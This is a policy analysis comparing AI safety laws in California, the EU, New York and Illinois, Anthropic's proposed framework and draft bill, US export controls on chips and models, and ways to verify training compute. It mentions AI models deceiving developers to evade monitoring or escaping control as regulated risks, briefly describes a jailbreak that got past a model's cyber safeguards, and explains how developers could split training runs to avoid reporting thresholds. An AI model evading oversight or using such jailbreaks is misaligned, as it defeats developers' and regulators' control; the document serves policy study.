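A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any business counts, including businesses unrelated to AI.

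The list of harms matters much more for large developers. Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Only large developers have to follow a published framework for catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments for the public, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing would not count as large, so it could train the world's most powerful model without having to assess any of the listed harms.

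### What California counts as a catastrophic risk

A risk has to meet every part of the definition:

- It is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm would be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- The harm would arise from a single incident.
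- In that incident, the model would act in one of three listed ways.

The first listed way is for an AI model to give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is to commit, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is to evade the control of its developer or user.

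The law has three exclusions. One covers lawful activity by the federal government, and another covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute. The most important covers information that is already public in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion because an open-weight model gives the same answers as its chatbot. This makes the law more durable than a company policy based on marginal risk, which can weaken as capable models spread.

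The definition also affects which incidents developers must report. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death or bodily injury, one from unauthorised access to a model's weights and the other from a loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that thresholds this high mean the Hugging Face breach would not have triggered anything.

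The fourth kind has no minimum amount of harm, so it might have applied. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But it excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, and lawyers could dispute whether the test was designed to produce what they did.

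California's legislators accepted that S.B. 53's trigger might become outdated, acknowledging in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The law requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year. That review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the law has no procedure for identifying harms that the definition omits.

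### The EU's open definition

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with over 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, regardless of the developer's revenue. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market. The effect can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

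Such a broad definition gives developers little idea of what to test. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, makes it more specific. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks in some other way. Signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
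- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Developers also have to look for other systemic risks. A developer lists the risks its model could pose in the areas named by the Act, considers factors such as how fast each harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it, and decides which risks are systemic. It assesses these in the same way as the four named risks. The developer makes the first judgement about which risks to add, and has an obvious reason to keep the list short.

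### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature originally set the harm threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, compared with more than 50 in California's law. Later amendments brought the act's definitions close to California's, and it takes effect in January 2027. The main remaining differences are procedural. New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York's act also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules.

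Illinois's S.B. 315 lists similar harms and differs from California's law mainly by requiring outside audits. Neither state's changes turn the closed list of harms into an open one, so the four cases below should have much the same outcome in all three states.

### Four cases under California and EU law

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue uses 3 x 10^26 operations to train a model and sells it in California and the EU. The company is a large frontier developer under California law, and the EU presumes that its model poses systemic risk. The table shows whether each law would require the company to assess each of four dangers.

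| Case | S.B. 53 | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps a student make a dangerous pathogen | Yes, if the help is expert-level and the other tests are met | Yes, as a named risk |
| The model attacks a payment network without human direction | Yes, if a single attack could do over $1 billion in damage | Yes, as a named risk |
| The model manipulates millions of voters | No | Yes, as a named risk |
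| People gradually lose control of important decisions to AI | No | Possibly, as loss of control or an added risk |

Suppose the student's pathogen experiment has failed and the model works out why from her description. A textbook may contain the general principles but not a diagnosis of her particular mistake, so the exclusion for public information probably wouldn't apply. The company could still argue that the risk isn't material, perhaps by citing the laboratory trial in which chatbots made no clear difference to novices. The Code covers accidents as well as anything that significantly lowers the barriers to an attack with a pathogen.

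California's list clearly covers a cyberattack in which an agent breaks into the network on its own initiative, and probably one in which a criminal launches the agent and then ignores it. But if the criminal watches and directs each step, the attack has meaningful human oversight and the agent hasn't evaded its user's control. The same model could then do the same $3 billion of damage without meeting the definition.

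That result is odd because the law's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers that prompted the law. Large developers already test whether their models can help human attackers, but the law doesn't clearly require these tests. The EU's Code does, because it covers that help as well as attacks by the model itself.

The single-incident rule creates another gap. If criminals used a model to rob 100 companies of $20 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single robbery would come near the threshold. A prosecutor might argue that a coordinated campaign was one incident, but this would be much harder to argue if the criminals were unconnected.

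**Mass manipulation.** California's list doesn't include persuading voters with false stories. Even if the stories provoked a riot that killed 60 people, the model would probably not have acted in any of the three listed ways. Fraud that a model commits autonomously could count, because the list includes theft by false pretence, but only if it took more than $1 billion in a single incident. The EU's Code lists manipulation explicitly, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ on whether to do so in their own policies.

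California's definition of catastrophic risk can't apply to a gradual loss of control, because it requires a single incident that causes a minimum amount of harm. For example, over ten years, banks, hospitals and ministries could hand more decisions to AI until their staff no longer knew how to take them back, without any single deadly incident.

The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model, which fits this case fairly well. But the loss would come from thousands of organisations relying on many companies' models, so each developer could reasonably say that its own model remained under control. An assessment might reveal the danger earlier, but no developer could remove it alone.

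The two laws also set different compute thresholds. If the company had used 5 x 10^25 operations, the EU would still have presumed that the model posed systemic risk, but California's law would not have covered it. An efficient model like DeepSeek-R1-0528 would fall below both thresholds, although the European Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk.

### How much certainty a closed list gives

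California's approach helps both developers and regulators. A developer knows before training which harms it has to study, and a prosecutor can point to a particular clause if the developer ignored one. Under the EU's definition, two careful companies could disagree about whether dependence on AI companions is a systemic risk, and a regulator would have trouble showing that either was wrong.

A closed list of harms still leaves some legal uncertainty, because lawyers can dispute whether help is "expert-level", whether supervision was "meaningful" and whether a risk is "material". These terms matter most for borderline models, where a company most needs a clear answer.

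The EU's search for other risks may also achieve fairly little. In the first section's example, unlisted hazards together carried a 2% risk. If the search found a quarter of that risk and the developers' measures were 40% effective, the risk would fall by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.26 points from the targeted rules on biology and cyber. But a closed list would remove none of the unlisted risk, and searching mostly costs the salaries of a few researchers. An open list therefore seems worth the lost certainty for a duty to assess.

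### Anthropic's June framework

A list of harms can also limit what a government may do. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, from June 2026, would cover developers that train models with over 10^25 FLOP and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. It would therefore cover a rich laboratory with no products, which S.B. 53 would mostly miss.

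Anthropic names four "enumerated risks": biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. Developers would test for each and publish the results. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that publishing safety practices, as several state laws require, is no longer enough on its own.

The framework gives governments several options for stopping dangerous models. Under one, an agency could ban further releases if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from a listed harm. It could also do so if the developer hadn't completed its reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or didn't have enough time or access. The ban would last until the developer fixed the problem.

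The last three grounds are useful because the agency would not have to prove that a model was dangerous. If a company refused to let anyone examine its model properly, the agency could block its next model for that reason alone. The evaluations would still focus on listed harms, but a general duty to cooperate would support them.

### The October draft bill

Politico published a draft federal bill from Anthropic on 16 October. The company confirmed that day that it was circulating a draft among lawmakers, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft puts many of the framework's ideas into legal language, but its power to stop a model is much narrower than the framework's.

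| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that can justify stopping a model | Any of the four enumerated risks | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from the developer's control |
| How serious the danger must be | A significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable, imminent risk to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage |
| Can missing or inadequate evaluations justify a ban? | Yes, in one option | Apparently not |
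| Who decides | An agency or a court, depending on the option | A federal judge in Washington, D.C. |
| State laws | Congress overrides them only with a regime as strong as the framework's best measures | Overrides some of them, including California's |

Under the bill described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an independent evaluator that found one of the listed risks to be imminent would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a judge to suspend the model.

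Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains how hard that would be. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, and the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would have to consider how a halt might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

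Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the draft's list omits harms such as AI-powered fraud. California's list includes fraud by a model acting alone. Among weapons, the draft's list names only biological ones, according to Politico, while California's also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that helped someone make a nerve agent could therefore threaten thousands of people without giving the judge a ground to stop it under the draft.

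The draft's grounds for a halt also omit automated research, although Hashim credits the draft with some other provisions on it. Anthropic included automated research in June because it could amplify other dangers. Such a danger is hard to call imminent, since a model that speeds up AI research may cause harm only through a successor that nobody has built yet.

Even the harm from a pathogen might not count as "imminent". Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model can guide an amateur through making a virus. No one is known to be planning an attack, and an attacker would need months in a laboratory after the release. The developer could argue that the harm isn't imminent, and if the model were open-weight, copies would be widespread by the time it was. Manipulation isn't on the list of harms, and a gradual loss of control would probably never count as imminent.

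### Anthropic's defence and its critics

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft takes its threshold directly from California law. The numbers are the same, but California uses them to help define which risks a company must study, and those risks only have to be foreseeable and material. The draft makes the numbers part of what the government must prove before a judge can stop a model. A high threshold reduces safety much less under California's law, because a company required to study a danger can start long before anyone could prove that it was imminent.

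He also argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. Anthropic has reason to worry, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and export controls led it to suspend two models in June. If officials could stop a model for any danger they considered serious enough, a president who disliked a company could use safety as a pretext to halt its models.

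In comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought that even someone who cared about safety might want a narrower shutdown power if they didn't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. He also preferred some of the draft's other provisions, including its rules on auditors' access to information.

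thezvi replies that a dangerous model has to come down first, with the legal argument afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI could be permanent. He adds that the evaluator, which the developer picks, may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If that evaluator is lenient, Commerce may never learn enough to persuade a judge.

The draft improves on some earlier proposals. A judge could stop a company's internal use of a model as well as its public release, which thezvi considers a big improvement. Developers would also have to report when a model breaks out of its test environment and gains access to outside systems, which S.B. 53 might not require.

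Cimino says the draft wouldn't replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. CNA, citing Politico, reports that the draft explicitly bars every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model. Both could be true if export controls don't count as suspensions, but a court would have to decide that in an emergency. Hashim says the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. A state therefore could not easily act on a danger outside the federal list.

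### Where a closed list makes sense

A closed list of harms is easier to defend in a law that lets the government stop a model than in one that requires a model to be studied. A mistaken halt can cost a company billions and cut off hospitals that use its model, while a mistaken assessment wastes some researchers' time. The government should therefore have to state and prove its reason for stopping a model.

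That doesn't require a list as short as Anthropic's, or a full court case before any restriction takes effect. Anthropic's June framework suggested allowing temporary emergency restrictions that would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. A law could combine that with a fourth ground covering any other danger of the same scale, and require stronger evidence for it, such as agreement from two independent evaluators. A president would have trouble using that ground as a pretext, but the law could still cover the nerve agent.

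The draft grants no rule-making power, which makes omissions from its list harder to fix. Hashim reports that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so stronger federal rules would need another act of Congress. The draft also seems to let only Congress add to the list, while taking away some of the states' power to cover what it omits.

After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino promised clearer limits on overriding state law and said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. He also described work on evaluator requirements and on letting the government adjust the pace of frontier development. None of the changes he announced would add a new kind of harm to the grounds for stopping a model. On 5 November, Baker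 Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft competing with several others.

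## Export controls: item lists and end-use clauses

Since about 1990, governments writing export law have had to choose between closed lists and open-ended powers. The lists name goods rather than harms. Open-ended provisions, called catch-all clauses, let officials control an unlisted item because of its intended user or use. The United States has now applied both methods to AI.

### How a control list works

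A control list describes each item in technical terms that an engineer can check. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the US list of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment and components. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the entry's strictest part covers any chip with a "total processing performance" (TPP) of at least 4,800, along with some less powerful chips.

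TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, over three times the limit.

An exporter first classifies its product against the control list, then checks whether the matching entry requires a licence for the destination. If it does, the exporter applies for one, and officials approve or refuse the application. Officials can change their review policy without changing the list. In January 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

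### How a catch-all clause works

A catch-all clause applies to an unlisted item if the item is intended for a forbidden use or user and the exporter either knows this or has received official notice. For example, a company can sell an ordinary pump to a dairy without a licence, but it needs one for the same pump if it learns that a buyer plans to make nerve gas. Under American rules, knowledge includes being aware that a forbidden use or user is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by refusing to ask.

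States added these clauses after Iraq bought equipment for its weapons programmes from Western companies during the 1980s. Some of it was ordinary industrial machinery that the lists did not cover. In December 1990, four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush's administration announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. It required exporters to get a licence for unlisted goods if they knew, or the government had told them, that the goods were for missiles or for chemical or biological weapons.

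The European Union included an end-use clause in its first dual-use regulation in 1994. Article 4 of the current regulation, from 2021, covers weapons of mass destruction and some military uses in countries under an arms embargo. National authorities can tell an exporter that it needs a licence. An exporter that knows its items are intended for one of these uses must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence.

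End-use clauses can cover goods that aren't on a control list, but only to prevent fairly specific harms. A catch-all for chemical weapons can cover an unlisted pump, but it doesn't let officials block a sale just because the pump is unusually powerful.

### What chip exports show about lists

An item list specifies exactly which products need a licence, so exporters can design products that don't. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, for the Chinese market. The Commerce Department changed the specification a year later to cover the H800, but DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

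Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370, just under a 2,400 limit in another part of the entry. It was much slower than the H100 at training but had very fast memory, which helps with inference, or running a finished model. The specification was based mostly on processing speed, at a time when inference was becoming a more important source of capability.

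Chip smuggling is a different problem, because the list already covers the chips involved. Smugglers typically buy through companies in other countries, then resell the chips or ship them on under false labels. Little of this trade is visible, so estimates of its size are uncertain. A 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

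The list makes smuggling easier to prosecute. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that anyone meant to build a weapon, which they might have had to do under a catch-all. But officials still have to find the chips under either kind of rule, and a buyer can easily evade a catch-all by lying about who will use them.

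In November 2026, Commerce began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion high. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts shipments to American-owned companies if the exporter reports them. The licence requirement lets officials check a buyer before the chips leave, but it also creates paperwork for many honest buyers in those countries.

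Lists also depend on correct classification, which is difficult for a factory that makes chips to someone else's design. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires factories to presume that certain advanced chips fall under the strictest part of 3A090 unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to do so when Commerce hasn't approved the designer, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

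### The reach and unevenness of catch-alls

Officials can use a catch-all much faster than they can rewrite a list. In April 2025, without first publishing a new specification, Commerce told Nvidia in an "is informed" letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on the company that receives it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, and that they often come before broader public rules.

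However, a letter doesn't bind the recipient's competitors, who may be selling something just as dangerous. Commerce doesn't publish its letters either, so other companies can't easily learn from them what to avoid. In Europe, Article 4 lets each member state decide whether suspicion of a forbidden use is enough to require a licence, so an exporter in one country may need a licence for a sale that a competitor across the border can make without one.

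An end-use clause based on knowledge also works only if someone finds out about the forbidden use, whereas a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,800 is on the item list regardless of what the seller knows about the buyer.

### Model weights on the list

President Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week, in January 2025. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide and added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations.

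The entry was a general capability control and used the same threshold as Executive Order 14110. A file of weights is reasonable to put on an export list because it is identifiable, one company can send it to another, and the recipient can run the model without the developer's classifiers. But the threshold might have missed a model as capable as GPT-5.

The entry never restricted anyone in practice. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It left the text in place, which made the list much less certain because exporters were confused about which older chip controls still applied. A year later, Commerce had to issue guidance that companies still needed a licence, as they had since 2023, to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in third countries. The National Law Review warns that some companies may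 have broken this requirement by reading the announcement too broadly.

Commerce formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, 22 months after adding it. Since then, a developer sending closed weights abroad has had no list entry to check, though Commerce could still use a catch-all control to block the export.

### The data-centre rule

The same November rule restricts what foreign data centres do with American chips. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't import H100s could often rent time on them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from using such rentals to get around the agency's limits on shipped chips.

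The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to covered companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Commerce counts data centres together if they operate as a single pool of computing, so an operator can't stay under the limit just by splitting the chips between connected buildings.

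At the speed assumed earlier for the draft treaty, 760 H100s would take about four years to reach 10^26 operations but only five months to reach 10^25. They could match the compute of DeepSeek-R1-0528's main training run in about seven weeks. The limit therefore makes it hard to train the largest models on rented chips but still allows companies to train efficient ones. A company might also rent from several unconnected data centres and train a different model at each.

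A company that rents most of one data centre may be covered even below the limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that Commerce reads an older rule, on hardware supplied "for" a Chinese company, as covering any data centre where such a company uses over half the computing power. Commerce claims the rule has always meant this and tells companies that broke it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls Commerce's claims about past deals contestable. An end-use clause can therefore create uncertainty about sales that companies thought were legal when they made them.

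The due-diligence duty gives the new control much of its force. An exporter must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether covered companies own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, Commerce presumes that the exporter knows about a forbidden use. The exporter must also consider whether an apparently unconnected customer is training models for a Chinese company.

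The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre starts serving covered companies above the limit a year later, its owner needs a licence. Owners of data centres that were already doing so before the rule took effect have 90 days to get one.

The Commerce Department exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for online shops and social media, because it doesn't consider them a comparable security threat. The exemption ties the rule more closely to risk, but the same chips can train a language model. An operator has to report that its customer uses the chips only for recommendations, and outsiders would have trouble confirming this without monitoring what the chips are running.

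### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Commerce first applied export controls to a running AI model five months before the data-centre rule. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes a letter of 12 June 2026 in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date for the requirement.

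The order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

Anthropic received the letter at 5.21 p.m. and, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), had 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5 became available to the public.

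Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) collects the press reports, which only partly agree. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had passed on a finding by one of his researchers. Politico reported that the National Security Agency had verified it. A Semafor source also cited a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to the model.

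Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. According to Rozenshtein's summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The public evidence isn't enough to show which account is closer to the truth.

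Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a catch-all power, applied by official notice, over items at unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown identifies several difficulties. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. The letter also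 covered every foreigner, although the military-intelligence clause concerns particular countries.

A lawsuit that might have resolved these questions ended before any judge ruled on the government's theory. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion, a California company whose Canadian developers had lost access, sued to have the directive set aside. Legion dropped the case after Commerce withdrew the order, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026).

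The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls need a physical chokepoint, such as a crate with a serial number or a warehouse that officials can inspect. An online model has no such chokepoint. A foreigner can hide their location, and an American can forward the model's answers to anyone. The institute also objects that GPT-5.5 stayed available although the same technique worked on it. Some observers suspected a political motive because Anthropic, the target, was already fighting its Pentagon ban in court.

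The directive was also hard to reconcile with Executive Order 14409, which had disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days earlier. Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model but still faced a licence requirement.

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners". *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes terms that also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. A source told Reuters that over 100 companies and institutions had access, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

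OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Sam Altman accepts the case for extensive testing but says, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases, including for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to a Reuters report carried by LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026).

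Fable 5 returned the next day with new safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout* explains that these block some cybersecurity requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Commerce had cut off every use of the two models, harmful or harmless, and mostly got a better hazard-specific safeguard in return. The threat of a shutdown probably sped this up. But Lutnick, quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, publicly said that officials had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which amounts to model approval without a published standard for passing.

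### Where export law fits AI

Export law works best for chips and model weights, because it is clear what the item is and when it changes hands. It works poorly for online access, because a model's weights can stay on a server in Virginia while millions of people abroad use the model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that officials then have no obvious way to say whether the export is the weights, the computation or the capability.

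Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, under which only certain answers would count as exports. American rules already treat information needed to develop or use a listed item as technology. Working attack code might qualify, while help with a tax return would not. Controlling only the answers that qualify would target the hazard much better than a ban on foreigners. But this would depend on the developer's classifiers, and officials issued the June directive because they thought the classifiers had failed.

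The table shows how the rules would apply to six cases after the November rule took effect.

| Case | Does the exporter or developer need a licence? |
|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s for a Brazilian company's data centre in Brazil | Yes, because of the destination |
| 1,000 H100s for a French data centre that will rent them all to a Chinese company | Yes, because of the end use |
| 2,000 H100s for a French data centre that will rent 500 to a Chinese company | Apparently not, if no other covered company uses it |
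| Closed weights sent to a company in France | Only if a catch-all applies |
| Online access for a user in France | Not normally, though Commerce claimed the power to require one in June |
| Open weights published for anyone to download | Generally not |

The French examples show why the data-centre rule is on firmer legal ground than the June directive. Its licence requirement covers shipping or transferring chips, which are physical goods, so Commerce doesn't have to claim that renting computing power is an export. The rule is also more practical, because a data centre can ask who owns a corporate customer that wants hundreds of chips, whereas Anthropic couldn't establish the nationality of hundreds of millions of users in 90 minutes.

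A control on weights can reasonably cover a foreign engineer who could copy them, but Rozenshtein warns that restricting foreign employees might also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff after two weeks, but only for Mythos 5.

Export law also has no settled way to decide which models are dangerous enough to control. Hoefer distinguishes between a test of what a model adds to the capabilities already available and a test of only whether it has a sensitive capability. Anthropic's defence relied on the first test, under which restricting Fable 5 would deny an attacker very little if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. The second test is easier to administer, because officials don't have to track every competing model, and it lets them act before a capability spreads, since they can't reverse the spread afterwards. But it could cover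 nearly every frontier model.

Without waiting for Congress, Commerce could publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Mayer Brown suggests doing this through 0Y521, a holding category for items that don't yet have a permanent place on the export control list. Every developer could then check its own models against those features, and Commerce would have to treat similar models alike.

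A sensible arrangement would let officials send a letter in an emergency, but the restriction would lapse after a few weeks unless they published a list entry or gave reasons that a court could review. Lutnick's letter had no such limit, though he lifted the controls in less than three weeks.

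## Checking compliance and enforcing the rules

A regulator checking an AI developer relies mostly on documents, most of which the developer wrote, whereas customs officers can physically inspect a shipment of chips. The regulator has to use these documents to establish whether the law covers the developer, whether the developer did what the law requires, and whether the required measures work. A compute threshold makes it fairly easy to tell whether the law covers a developer. If the law requires safeguards against a specific hazard, testers can check whether they work, for example by asking a model for help with a pathogen. But good tests are expensive and soon go out of date.

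### Whether the law covers a developer

Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to confirm that a figure is right or that a developer disclosed every training run. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) summarises an open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who want the EU to build the capacity to verify compute use and test results itself.

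The best check available now is cloud billing records. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents, for how many hours, and how the chips connect to each other. An inspector can use these records to calculate the most computation the customer could have done, though they don't show what the customer trained. Suppose a developer rented H100s for a total of 5 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most about 2 x 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so the rental can't have exceeded about 3.6 x 10^25 operations. The inspector could rule out a training run above the American threshold of 10^26 without seeing any code, but couldn't rule out one above the European threshold of 10^25.

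Cloud records don't help when a developer owns its data centres. Electricity meters cover those sites too, but Ansari notes that a climate simulation can draw power in much the same way as AI training, and nobody has published an error rate for telling them apart. Officials can therefore use meter readings to decide which sites to investigate, but not to establish what computation ran there.

Training compute is harder to count when a run is spread across several sites. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter article from around autumn 2024, warns that if cloud companies only have to identify customers above a compute threshold, evaders will know how small to make each piece of a run. For example, a company could split a run of 1.2 x 10^26 operations equally among four cloud providers. Each provider would see 3 x 10^25 operations and have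 no reason to report them.

Ansari describes a proposal for providers to track chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the threshold. A warning at a quarter of 10^26 would go off at all four providers. A regulator would still have to collect the warnings and work out that the four customers were the same company, so providers would need to check who owns each customer. If the company used ten providers, each would see only 1.2 x 10^25 and none would issue a warning.

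Splitting a training run across sites is difficult because chips in different places have to keep exchanging updates to the same model. When the article appeared, it wasn't clear whether developers could do this across data centres with different owners. But large companies want to spread training over their own sites because one site may not have enough electricity, so the methods will probably improve even if nobody is trying to evade the law. A regulator can ask a known developer to add up the computing power it uses across its sites, but will have more difficulty with a developer it has never heard of.

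Chips could eventually report their own use. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist an owner who wants to falsify them. Another design would put thousands of tiny security blocks on each chip to deduct every authorised computation from a usage allowance. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up only 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors, so the obstacle is the lack of working prototypes rather than space. For domestic law, where most developers are known and fairly cooperative, cloud records and their own training logs are probably good enough.

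A trigger based on a dangerous capability would be much harder to check, for the same reasons as Anthropic's CB-2 finding.

### Whether the developer did what the law requires

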